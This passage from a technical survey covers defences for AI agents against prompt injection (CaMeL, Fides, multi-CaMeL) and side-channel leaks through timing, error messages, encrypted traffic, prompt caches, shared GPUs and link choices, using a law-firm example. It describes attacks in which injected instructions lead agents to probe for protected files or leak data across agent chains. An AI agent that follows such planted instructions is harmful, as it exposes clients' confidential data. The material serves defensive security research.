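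The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A firm labelling its own data has no list of the attacks it will face, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusted would pass the trust check.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes a 67% completion rate for CaMeL across the benchmark. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it also completed 18 with checks. These results don't contradict the 67% figure, because the uncertainty is large with so few tasks and banking suits these defences badly. Five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs without checks, and none succeeded in 588 with them.

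Garby and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of the banking attacks needed a tool that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Planning before reading defeats most of these attacks without labels. In one exception, the user asked CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file. The planted instruction worked when the checks were off.

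### What the guarantee covers and assumes

According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add steps to it, and that policies apply to the data that goes into each tool call. This guarantee holds whatever the injected text says.

The guarantee does not ensure that a message is true. An attacker could make Ms Adeyemi miss the hearing just by planting text with the wrong date on the court's page, because the assistant would send her that date.

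It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which fails if a harness pastes incoming mail into the user's message. Costa and colleagues likewise treat tool descriptions as trusted, so their model doesn't cover poisoned descriptions. Labels, policies and the software that applies them must also be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

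The tools must also have clear meanings. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that rules about clicks and keystrokes make no sense for an agent that operates a browser directly. They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests those clicks produce.

Finally, the guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated everything from the coordinator as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent followed its rules, but the data lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to the next.

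Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks therefore rarely got through the gap in their tests, though an attacker who knew of it could target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

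### When a secret decides what happens

A secret can leak without any of its content being sent if it determines whether a harmless action happens. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. Suppose the lawyer tells the assistant to look up the small-claims rules if Ms Adeyemi would settle for less than £10,000. The request to the court's website contains nothing from her file, but anyone who sees it and knows which case it concerns learns something about the lowest amount she would accept.

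Repeating a request can reveal more. A program that fetched a page once for every £1,000 she would accept would disclose the figure to the nearest thousand. Errors also leak information. If the program stops when the file contains no settlement figure, the absence of the next request reveals this.

*PolicySniff* (2026), a study of leaks through shared graphics processors, reports that CaMeL's designers analysed these problems themselves. They discussed conditional requests to outside services, errors that change the agent's later actions, and a timing example. CaMeL's strict mode gives an action the label of any data that determined whether it would run. The look-up of the small-claims rules would then count as derived from Ms Adeyemi's file, and a policy that protects the file would refuse it. The timing example would not work because it needs a clock and the interpreter has none.

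Tallam and Miller describe CaMeL as leaving out side channels, which is hard to reconcile with this account. They suggest practical limits, such as capping loops that depend on secrets and merging repeated requests into one. With a cap of ten requests, there are 11 possible counts (zero to ten), so the count can leak at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

Garby and colleagues found two ways past CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter labels a variable when a secret causes the program to change it. If the secret causes the program to leave the variable unchanged, the interpreter adds no label, but the old value still reveals the secret. This problem has been known since the 1970s and affects any system that tracks only the steps a program actually takes.

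The other gap is in the software around the interpreter, which has the model retry after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can leak one bit. Researchers usually tolerate one bit per run, but CaMeL doesn't track labels across retries, so a program that repeatedly fails and restarts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the problem and censor error messages to reduce it, but they offer no formal guarantee.

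Fides enforces explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies or transforms but not what an observer infers from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues deliberately left out these implicit flows because they considered non-interference too restrictive for a useful agent. They also left out timing and network packet sizes. When researchers tested Fides against an observer who studied an agent's browsing choices, it barely reduced what the observer could infer.

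An outsider can exploit these flows more easily in some designs than in others. CaMeL's planner never reads the outsider's text, so a leaky condition would normally have to come from the lawyer's own request. In the Fides tests, the harness hid untrusted data but not confidential data, so the planning model chose its next step with secrets in its context.

Some newer systems track implicit flows from the start. In *SPA* (2026), every step inside a branch or loop inherits the label of the data that controls it. Garby and colleagues went further and designed a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference. That form still allows a program to leak whether its run finished.

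### Labels that spread

The main practical objection is that labels only become stricter. Suppose the assistant reads Ms Adeyemi's file, which she and the lawyer may read, and then a file that only the lawyer and a Mr Okafor may read. The lawyer is the only person on both lists, so the assistant can no longer write to either client. Researchers call this label creep.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how far better system design can reduce the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. They simulated groups of agents, mostly five, working through random tasks of 20 connected tool calls, without using a language model. Any agent that handled labelled data kept the label, even if it only passed the data on.

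Labels spread least in groups where every agent could contact every other agent, because no intermediary picked up labels on the way. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the share of affected calls. Confining sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the spread, as did using more agents, although the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread, and the researchers concluded that systems also need a way to remove labels safely.

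The law firm could start a fresh session for each client, with no shared memory, so Ms Adeyemi's file would never restrict an email to Mr Okafor. That works for most of its correspondence, but not for a task such as comparing settlements across clients.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced the model's output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) tested this on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B. The method removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of test episodes. This is a good rate for a statistical method, and almost all of the attacks kept their labels. But because the method uses an estimate instead of a fixed rule, it loses the certainty that labels were meant to provide.

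### Writing the rules and approving exceptions

Somebody also has to write the policies. Costa and colleagues managed with three general policies for AgentDojo, but Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of connected services could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Because an agent's permissions should change with its task, Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that let software work out how each new rule changes what an agent can do overall.

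Labels also need upkeep. Fides can use an email's sender and recipients as its list of permitted readers, but other people may have received the email since. *APPA* (2026), which combines labels by the same rule as Fides, accepts unlabelled tools, so a firm can introduce the system gradually. Its protection is weaker where labels are missing.

CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker that examines the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an irreversible step. When a plan fails, the checker reports the path that breaks the rule, and the model can repair the plan. Because the checker simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

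Even under a perfect policy, some legitimate work breaks the rules, such as the lawyer sending a settlement offer to the opposing solicitor. Information-flow systems handle these cases by declassification, which releases selected secret data, and endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes both as established kinds of controlled exception.

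A person can grant each exception, but this brings back approval fatigue. According to TechSpot, frequent confirmation prompts could frustrate CaMeL's users. Labels do, however, let the harness ask the lawyer whether the solicitor may see information from Ms Adeyemi's file, which is much more informative than a request for permission to send an email. The harness also doesn't need to ask about messages that already satisfy the rules.

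Garby and colleagues let the planning model write endorsements into its program before it read any outside data. Their agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL completed with its checks on. Without endorsements, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. With endorsements, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one when the user has told the agent to follow the file's payment instructions.

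A narrow release rule, like the one for the fixed reminder that carries only a hearing date, is safer than a general one. Fides allows something similar for short answers, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their benchmark tests, so their results don't show how well it works. Garby and colleagues object that, on any given run, nobody can tell whether a short answer that passes is the intended release or a leak. The firm would also have to cap the number of short answers, as it would cap web fetches.

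## What delays, error messages and response sizes give away

Labels can keep the contents of Ms Adeyemi's file out of an email, but an outsider may only want to know whether the file exists. Her landlord, for example, might want to know whether she has been to a lawyer. The law firm lets visitors to its website ask the assistant general questions, so he can ask about her and watch how it responds. Security engineers call a system an oracle if its behaviour reveals something its owner meant to keep hidden. Qi and colleagues' example of a side channel is an observer inferring whether a record exists from the time a query takes.

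### Three signs that a record exists

Suppose the landlord asks whether the firm has a letter ready for Ms Adeyemi. The assistant searches the client database and replies, as instructed, that it can't discuss clients. Its behaviour could still differ in three ways depending on whether her name is in the database.

- The database may take longer when it finds her, because it then has to fetch her record.
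- The database may answer "forbidden" if her record exists and "not found" if it doesn't, and the assistant may pass on the difference.
- If a record comes back, the model has more text to work from, so it may write a longer reply, or one that reaches a length limit and breaks off.

Ordinary software often leaks in these ways. GCVE, a public database of software flaws, links 364 flaws to differences between responses. One of these, published in October 2026, was in the security software UTMStack. Its password reset function returned a success code for registered email addresses and a server error for unregistered ones, so anyone could check whether a person had an account. GCVE's *Observable Timing Discrepancy* lists 401 flaws in which the time an operation takes reveals information.

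Agent software has had at least one confirmed flaw of this kind. OSV's *OpenClaw safeBins file-existence oracle information disclosure* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's decision to allow certain shell commands could depend on whether a file named in the command existed on the machine. Someone able to submit commands could therefore test for configuration files or stored secrets, one name at a time. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4040* (2026) also lists the flaw, which has a severity score of 4.3 out of 10.

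A related leak can reveal whether a particular document is in the private store that an assistant searches before answering. Li, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on medical consultations in *BudgetLeak*. They asked each patient's question 14 times, raising the maximum answer length from 10 to 270 tokens, and compared each answer with the doctor's real reply. If the consultation was in the store, the answers came closer to the real reply more quickly as they grew longer. With a small Llama model, the method was right 98.2% of the time, against 76.1% for the best earlier method. When set to wrongly flag only one in 1,000 consultations that weren't in the store, it found 42.9% of those that were.

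This attacker knew which components the assistant used and had similar documents to practise on. Without either advantage, accuracy fell to 86.0% with Llama and 66.5% with another small model, Mistral. The attacker also had to have the text of the consultation already, and the stores held only 8,000 entries. This is also not a pure side channel, because the attacker reads the answers as well as controlling their length. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that relies on content alone, in which the attacker asks questions specific to one document and checks whether the answers contain its facts.

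Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how reliably a visitor can use the response time of an agent or an MCP server to tell whether a record exists. The established results on delay come from ordinary software. Most of the known flaws collected in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) are failures to check input, but this may only reflect what people have looked for.

### What an agent adds

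The programmer of an ordinary website can decide what an outsider sees when a query fails. An agent's reply comes from a model that has the full error text in its context and may repeat it, for example by telling the landlord that it lacks permission to open Ms Adeyemi's file.

Tool authors have good reasons to make errors informative. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, note that the MCP specification treats errors as feedback that lets the model correct itself and retry. Nearly all of the 3,001 error messages they collected from 150 widely used MCP servers included the cause of the failure. Yan and colleagues add that developers build detailed logs and stack traces (lists of the functions running when a program failed) into their servers to monitor them.

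An agent may also retry a failed query. If it tries three times before replying, the landlord's single wait includes three lookups. As long as he knows how many there were and the model's own delay varies little, he can learn as much from the total as from three separate timings. How often agents retry depends on the model and the error message. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), five of six open models repeated a call in at most 37% of cases after a temporary error, and one of those five never did. When the error message was only "Operation failed," the five OpenAI models that Xu and Wu tested were more persistent. They repeated the call and got past a rate limit in 59% of runs.

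An attacker who can't query an agent directly may be able to make it probe a system for them. In *Causality Laundering*, an injected instruction tells an agent to read a protected file. A policy blocks the read, but the error message is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. The agent then emails that fact to the attacker, as instructed. The email contains nothing from the file, so a system that labels only the results of successful reads won't stop it. An instruction could also list many file names, and the agent could report in one message which of them exist.

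An outsider can sometimes bypass the assistant and call an MCP server directly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers on the open internet and found at least one authentication weakness in 380. A direct caller sees the server's exact error text and can time its responses without the variation that the model adds.

### How many times the observer has to ask

Suppose the database takes *d* longer on average when a name is there, and individual times have a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. The landlord knows both averages, perhaps from timing names he already knows are there or not. He times *n* queries and guesses whichever average is closer to their mean.

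The mean of *n* independent measurements has a spread of only *s*/√*n*. The landlord guesses wrong when the mean strays more than *d*/2 in the wrong direction. If the times follow a normal curve, the probability of this is

*Q*(*d*√*n* / 2*s*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies more than *x* standard deviations above its centre. Take the invented values *d* = 10 ms and *s* = 20 ms. The landlord is wrong about 40% of the time after one measurement, 16% after 16 and 2.3% after 64. The number he needs grows with the square of *s*/*d*, so doubling the spread means four times as many queries.

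Timing the assistant's whole reply takes many more questions, because model calls vary in length. *Causality Laundering* reports that a single call takes between 100 ms and several seconds, so the spread might be 500 ms. Detecting the same 10 ms difference with a 2.3% error would then take 40,000 questions. But if finding a record leads the assistant to make an extra model call that adds one second, four questions are enough.

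Error codes and sizes can have more than two values. Suppose there are *k* equally likely answers, and the observer reads the right one with probability *p*. If the errors are spread evenly over the other answers, the information gained is

log₂ *k* − *H*(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(*k* − 1) bits,

where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The first term is what a perfect reading would give. The second subtracts the uncertainty about whether the reading is right, and the third the uncertainty about which other answer is true if it is wrong.

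For a yes-or-no question, the third term is zero. The landlord learns about 0.03 bits from one timing with a 40% error rate, and about 0.84 bits from 64 timings combined, which have a 2.3% error rate. If he uses the size of a reply to tell which of eight kinds of case a client has, and is right 90% of the time, he learns 2.25 of a possible 3 bits. If the replies "forbidden" and "not found" consistently distinguish the two answers, there is no noise and he learns the full bit from one question.

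Even odds are a reasonable assumption for a landlord who already suspects that Ms Adeyemi has a lawyer, but not for someone who tests 1,000 names of which only one belongs to a client. With a 2.3% error rate, that person would get about 23 false alarms and would have to time those names again.

### Deciding before looking

The most reliable defence is to check whether the caller may see client records before querying the database. If visitors may see none, the harness can refuse all such requests in the same way, so neither the delay nor the error depends on whether Ms Adeyemi is a client. OpenClaw's developers applied this principle to fix their flaw. The new check examines only the text of the command, not the disk, and blocks options that name files.

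These steps are harder to order when permission depends on the record. If each lawyer may open only her own clients' files, the system has to find out whose client Ms Adeyemi is before it can refuse. The firm can have the database search only the records that the caller may read, so that another lawyer's client and a stranger both produce an empty result, though the response times may still differ slightly. Restricting the search also helps against the attack on medical consultations, since a document that the search leaves out can't affect the answer.

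Either method works only if the harness passes on the visitor's identity, as it does with a credential broker. Otherwise the database treats the landlord's question as the firm's own.

### What uniform errors cost an agent

Where a difference remains, the server can return one message for both "forbidden" and "not found". However, agents may need informative errors to recover. Xu and Wu tested this in September 2026 by replaying tasks from a standard tool-use benchmark, making one call fail and varying the error text. They used 24 scenarios for each of seven kinds of failure and ran each scenario three times with each model and error text. The table gives the average percentage of runs in which the agent recovered. The last column, which is not from their study, covers whether stating the cause could reveal that a record exists.

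| Failure | "Operation failed." | Cause stated | Cause and a correct next step | Could the cause reveal a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83 | 79 | 82 | No |
| Missing required field | 86 | 88 | 88 | No |
| Wrong tool | 80 | 81 | 81 | No |
| Expired credentials | 61 | 82 | 84 | No |
| Missing resource | 98 | 98 | 97 | Yes |
| Missing permission | 0 | 0 | 53 | Yes, if permission depends on the record |
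| Rate limit reached | 59 | 5 | 88 | No |

Replacing every error message with "Operation failed." would lower the agents' success rate on expired credentials by 21 percentage points with no benefit, since that error doesn't reveal who is in the database. The firm only needs to merge the two errors that depend on the records, and for those the agents did as well with the vague message as when told the cause. The 98% for missing resources may overstate how well agents recover, because the failed calls used identifiers such as −999999 and the task named the right one. A misspelt client name would be harder to correct.

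A uniform error can still name a remedy. When permissions were missing, no run recovered until the message did so, and naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%. The firm could return the same text whether a record doesn't exist or the user lacks access to it, stating that no record is available to this user and naming the login tool. This is also safer than always answering "not found", which might lead a lawyer's assistant to create a second file for an existing client.

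The wording of error messages matters more with newer models, which follow them more literally. When Xu and Wu added a terminal command that the agents could not run to the error message, average recovery from expired credentials fell from 82% to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest model they tested, recovery fell from 75% to 6%, although the agent had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

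An agent that doesn't recover from an error can fail the whole task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) analysed 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Difficult tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so recovery doesn't explain the whole gap.

Another approach leaves the refusal informative and restricts what the agent does next. The defence in *Causality Laundering* records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. It blocked the email about the protected file in a hand-built test with no model involved, and each check took less than a millisecond. It links a refusal only to the next call, so an attacker who puts other steps in between may get through. It may also block a harmless email sent just after a refusal.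 A uniform error avoids both problems because it gives the agent no information to pass on.

### Padding replies

Padding hides a reply's length by filling the reply out to a fixed size or to the nearest of a few sizes. With four sizes, the padded length can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Padding works against someone who sees only sizes, such as an observer of encrypted traffic. The landlord reads the text and can ignore blank space at the end, so the firm needs to give him the same reply, word for word, to every question about a named person, whatever the assistant found. Padding would not stop the attack on medical consultations either, because that attack compares the words.

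Length limits need similar care, because a reply cut off mid-sentence or a notice that the harness has shortened a result reveals that the full text was longer.

### Fixed, batched and random delays

Returning every answer after the same fixed time stops response times from leaking information, provided that time is long enough for the slowest lookup. For example, the harness could hold every database answer until exactly 200 ms after the query. This would hide the 10 ms difference, and the wait is short compared with the model's own calls. Any lookup that took longer than 200 ms would still stand out.

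One database can meet such a limit with little overhead, but a single limit for all tools would add long delays, so each tool needs its own. *TraceLab* (2026) reports that coding agents' tool calls took 16.8 seconds on average. For Claude, 70% of calls finished within a second, while the 4.9% that took over a minute accounted for 92% of the total time. Holding every call for a minute would make most of them at least 60 times slower and would still expose those that run longer.

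The limit also has to cover the reply the landlord sees. If the model takes longer to write its reply when it has found a record, the difference in timing reappears after the database has answered.

Batching, which releases answers only at regular intervals, usually adds less overhead but still leaks information when a small delay pushes an answer into the next release. If releases are 100 ms apart, a lookup that takes 10 ms longer will miss its release about one time in ten. An observer who controls when a query starts can make this happen more often by timing the query to finish close to a release.

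Adding a random delay makes the measurement slower but does not remove the signal. A delay with spread *r* raises the total spread from *s* to √(*s*² + *r*²). With *r* = 60 ms, the spread in the earlier example grows from 20 ms to about 63 ms, and the landlord needs 640 measurements instead of 64 for the same 2.3% error. The two averages are still 10 ms apart, so he can find the difference with enough requests.

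Delays can also change what the agent decides. In *ChronosAttack*, Vashagh (2026) delayed genuine tool responses without altering them, which changed the order in which agents received evidence. In vulnerable settings, this moved the decisions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly towards the attacker's target. Gemini 3.6 Flash moved in the opposite direction, and DeepSeek V4 Flash was more stable. A harness that adds random delays to several calls at once should therefore collect all the responses before giving them to the model in a fixed order.

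### Limiting the number of questions

Qi and colleagues include per-tool budgets and rate limits among their defences. In the delay example, the landlord is wrong about 21% of the time if he is limited to ten questions. If the firm also adds the random wait, he learns no more from ten questions than he would from one without the wait, and he is wrong 40% of the time. Neither measure helps if the assistant passes on "forbidden" or "not found", because he then needs only one question.

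He could also come back the next day or open more accounts, so limits work better for users who have to log in than for anonymous visitors. The firm could instead limit lookups of the same name across all visitors. But if the landlord hit that limit early, he would learn that somebody else had been asking about Ms Adeyemi.

Limits interrupt honest agents too, and the error message largely determines whether they carry on. In Xu and Wu's tests, agents that received the GitHub server's message, "Wait before retrying.", recovered in only 6% of runs. They recovered in 88% when the message also named the call to repeat, so a firm that sets tight limits should include the call in its own message.

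## What outside observers learn from an agent's traffic and choices

The landlord had to question the assistant, so the firm could refuse the questions, answer them all the same way or limit their number. Other observers can learn from the assistant without asking it anything. The firm's internet provider carries its encrypted traffic, a stranger may run programs on the same hardware as its model, and a website's owner can see which pages the assistant opens. They don't need the assistant to obey a hidden command, so even a model that ignores every prompt injection can leak information to them.

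### Token lengths in encrypted replies

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its length. On most web connections, an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. Chat services usually stream replies, sending each token as the model produces it, so anyone who can see the packets can work out how long each token is. Packet lengths would reveal little if the service sent the whole reply at once.

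*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) summarises an attack on this weakness that Roy Weiss and colleagues published in 2024. The attack worked out token lengths from packet sizes, then used a language model trained for the purpose to write plausible sentences with tokens of those lengths. Weiss and colleagues called it a keylogging attack, but it recovered the assistant's replies, not what the user typed. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token.

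The speed of a reply can also leak information. Many services use a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model then checks in one step. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives faster. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr showed in 2024 that a network observer can measure these timing differences and infer properties of the prompt or the reply.

### Whisper Leak

Some providers send several tokens in each packet, which hides the length of any single token. McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could still tell what a conversation was about. Their test topic was the legality of money laundering, which a client might ask a law firm's assistant about. They had a model write 100 versions of the question and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the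 sizes and arrival times of the packets, holding out a fifth of the versions for testing.

McDonald and Bar Or rated classifiers with a single score that combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. The score reaches 100% when the classifier perfectly separates conversations on the topic from all others. The best classifier scored over 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's three Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%.

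Very little real traffic concerns money laundering, so the researchers projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For the same 17 models, projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, which means an internet provider could pick out a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms.

That projection rests on too few ordinary conversations. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%. One false alarm among about 2,340 questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce that drop. A test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, which in the projected traffic would mean ten false alarms for each conversation on the topic. An observer with 20% recall would then flag 50 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative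 reading, although they found the classifiers improved with more training data.

The experiment tested one topic, using single questions to models without tools. An observer would have to train a classifier for each topic and each model, and retrain it when a provider changed how it sends replies.

### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and resistant to the defences.

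| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of random length added to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
| Five tokens sent at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Dummy packets at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

They measured the first defence on live traffic and simulated the other two on recorded traffic. Each helped only a little because each hides only part of the pattern. Random text, for example, disguises sizes but not timing.

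In the simulation, sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most models. But two of Alibaba's models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored about 99% on them. For Grok 3 mini, adding dummy packets reduced the score of classifiers that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1%.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed fixes by October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. All the scores for the 28 models predate the fixes. McDonald and Bar Or think that adding random text, as Microsoft does, probably makes the attack impractical with current techniques.

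An agent can often avoid the problem more easily than a chatbot can. Streaming lets people watch text appear, but a harness has to wait for a complete tool call before running it. If the firm turned streaming off for the assistant's intermediate steps, an observer would see only the total length and duration of each reply. Some information would still leak, since other work from 2024 found that total response time could reveal, for example, which language a model was translating into.

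### Recognising the agent and its user

An agent's traffic has more structure than a chatbot's because each tool produces its own pattern of data transfers. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, recorded encrypted traffic between users and cloud-based agents. A web search produced one burst of data for the results and another for the summary. Image generation began with a short text, followed by a long pause and a large transfer.

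AgentPrint divides an agent's traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and gives the counts to a neural network. The researchers trained it on 50 agents, using prompts that made each one perform its speciality. AgentPrint identified the agent in use with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so 1 is perfect. This result assumes the user has one of the 50 agents. When the researchers added agents the network had never seen, the median score stayed above 0.80.

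The specialist agents someone uses can reveal information about them. A user who regularly opens a disease-diagnosis agent is probably a doctor or a patient. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and had a system name the three most likely groups for each user. The right group was among the three 73.9% of the time for 3,306 simulated users in occupations that make heavy use of language models, and 58.9% of the time across all 923 occupations in their data. For 49 real people, whose preferences among agents the researchers collected, it was among the three 69.1% of the time. Three random guesses out of 12 equally common groups would include the right one 25% of the time.

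An observer can infer more about a user who is seen using more different agents, so a lawyer who does everything through one general assistant reveals less than someone with a separate agent for each task. AgentPrint also did worse when Liang and colleagues adapted it to the harder task of recognising the topic of a question put to a general agent. It identified the right category for 43% of single questions and 16% of conversations.

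An observer also has to find the agent's traffic among the other traffic leaving a building. AgentPrint's test with unfamiliar traffic added other agents but not ordinary software. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to detect unapproved agents in a small test on one Windows workstation. Two rules based on behaviour alone also flagged every program that behaved like an agent but contacted a service with no AI, which suggests that ordinary software could cause false alarms. They also point out that providers often share a delivery network with unrelated services, so a connection's destination may not identify the provider.

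When the agent runs on the firm's own computer, the internet provider can usually see which domains it visits as well. Liang and colleagues retested an attack that infers private information from the sequence of domains. The attack identified the broad topic of single questions with an F1 of 0.73, but its score for inferring personal traits from conversations was only 0.08.

They also adapted the SkillWatermark attack, which plants conditional instructions so that the agent's traffic changes shape depending on a private fact about the user. A network observer inferred the fact correctly in about two-thirds of the runs in which the instruction took effect. Because this covert channel depends on planted instructions, resistance to prompt injection would help against it, but not against AgentPrint, which only observes traffic.

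### Timing a shared prompt cache

Other customers of a model service can learn things that a network observer cannot. If a service stores the beginnings of recent prompts, it starts replying sooner to a new prompt that begins the same way. An attacker can therefore send a guess and time the first token. A fast start suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with that beginning, and the attacker can then extend the guess. *PolicySniff* cites a study that used this method to recover parts of confidential system prompts with ordinary user access. Some services also match prompts by meaning, and McDonald and Bar Or describe an attack that uses this to infer the content of other users' requests.

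When a cache matches exact beginnings of prompts, a secret is harder to confirm the later it appears. The assistant's prompt starts with the firm's general instructions and its list of tools, so those are the easiest parts to test. Ms Adeyemi's name comes later, and an attacker who wanted to confirm it would first have to reproduce everything before it. That is easier when many customers share some of the earlier text, such as the standard instructions of a popular agent.

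Giving each customer a separate cache removes the signal because one customer's prompts can no longer speed up another's replies. Neither *Beyond Data Privacy* nor PolicySniff estimates how much extra computation this would require, but the way agents work suggests that the amount is modest. An agent resends its whole history at each step, and the customer's own cache would still save the provider from reprocessing it. The provider would repeat work only on text that different customers have in common. A law firm whose lawyers must not see each other's files would want a separate cache for each lawyer.

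### Inferring an approval rule on a shared processor

Some agents' system prompts tell them whether to ask the user before taking a serious action. An attacker planning a prompt injection would want to know which agents act without asking. *PolicySniff* examines whether a program running on the same graphics processor (GPU) as the model can detect which instruction an agent was given.

The leak comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which a model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few for each token. Earlier text influences which experts the model uses, so the approval rule changes the selection even when the task is the same. Some software runs each selected expert as a separate piece of work, so the selection affects the running time. The attacker's program repeatedly times a small job of its own, which takes longer when the model is busy on the same GPU.

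The researchers ran an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, under each of two rules of equal length, one telling it to ask before acting and the other to act before asking. The main study used 120 scenarios involving operations such as deleting files and disclosing data, and the researchers fixed their method before collecting the results. When the user had not approved the action, the timing attack identified the rule with 94.2% accuracy, or about 0.68 bits out of a possible 1. Accuracy was still 88.8% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both rules, so the timing revealed information about the rule that the decision did not.

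This attacker must know both candidate rules, the exact task and the order of requests, and must run the same model on the same GPU beforehand to see how long each rule takes. No third program can be using that part of the GPU. The probing is also conspicuous because it raised the model's median running time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Probing less often reduced that to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy in that comparison fell to 62.5%. The researchers did not test whether knowing the rule makes a later injection more likely to succeed.

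The simplest defence is to keep untrusted programs off the GPU that serves the agent. The researchers' timing program detected nothing when it ran on a separate partition of the same GPU, and did no better than guessing on a different GPU. In a hardware simulation, keeping the amount of activity constant also brought the attack's accuracy close to chance, but it more than doubled the time the circuits were active.

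A third defence moves the approval rule from the model to a trusted broker. The model always proposed the action, and the broker decided whether it needed approval. The attack's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 47.4% on the cases it could still classify, and the broker made the right decision in all 48 test cases. Keeping passwords out of the context follows the same principle. However, the broker in this test received a correct description of each action, whereas a real one would have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

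### A website that learns from the links an agent follows

A website's owner can infer what an agent is working on from the links it follows, without intercepting network traffic or sharing a GPU with it. Suppose the assistant is researching whether a tenant with a damp flat can withhold rent. It opens a page with links on eviction and repairs, and chooses repairs. The next page has links on compensation and ending the tenancy, and it chooses compensation. The assistant has sent the site nothing from Ms Adeyemi's file, but the owner now has a fair idea of what her lawyer is working on.

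Liang and colleagues built SNOOP, a system that does this automatically. Their attacker runs a website and can place one further-reading link on a page that the agent visits while working. The attacker doesn't know the user's question and can't see the agent's visits to other sites.

The first experiment compared six signals that a website could observe. In each test, a page offered four subjects, only one of which matched what the agent needed. The table gives the share of probes that got a response and the share of responses that the site interpreted correctly. The last column applies the previous section's formula for information gained, with *k* = 4. The formula assumes that the four subjects are equally likely and that errors are evenly spread.

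| Signal | What the site observes | Probes answered | Read correctly | Bits per answered probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which link the agent opens | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.57 |
| Presence | Whether it opens an optional link | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.35 |
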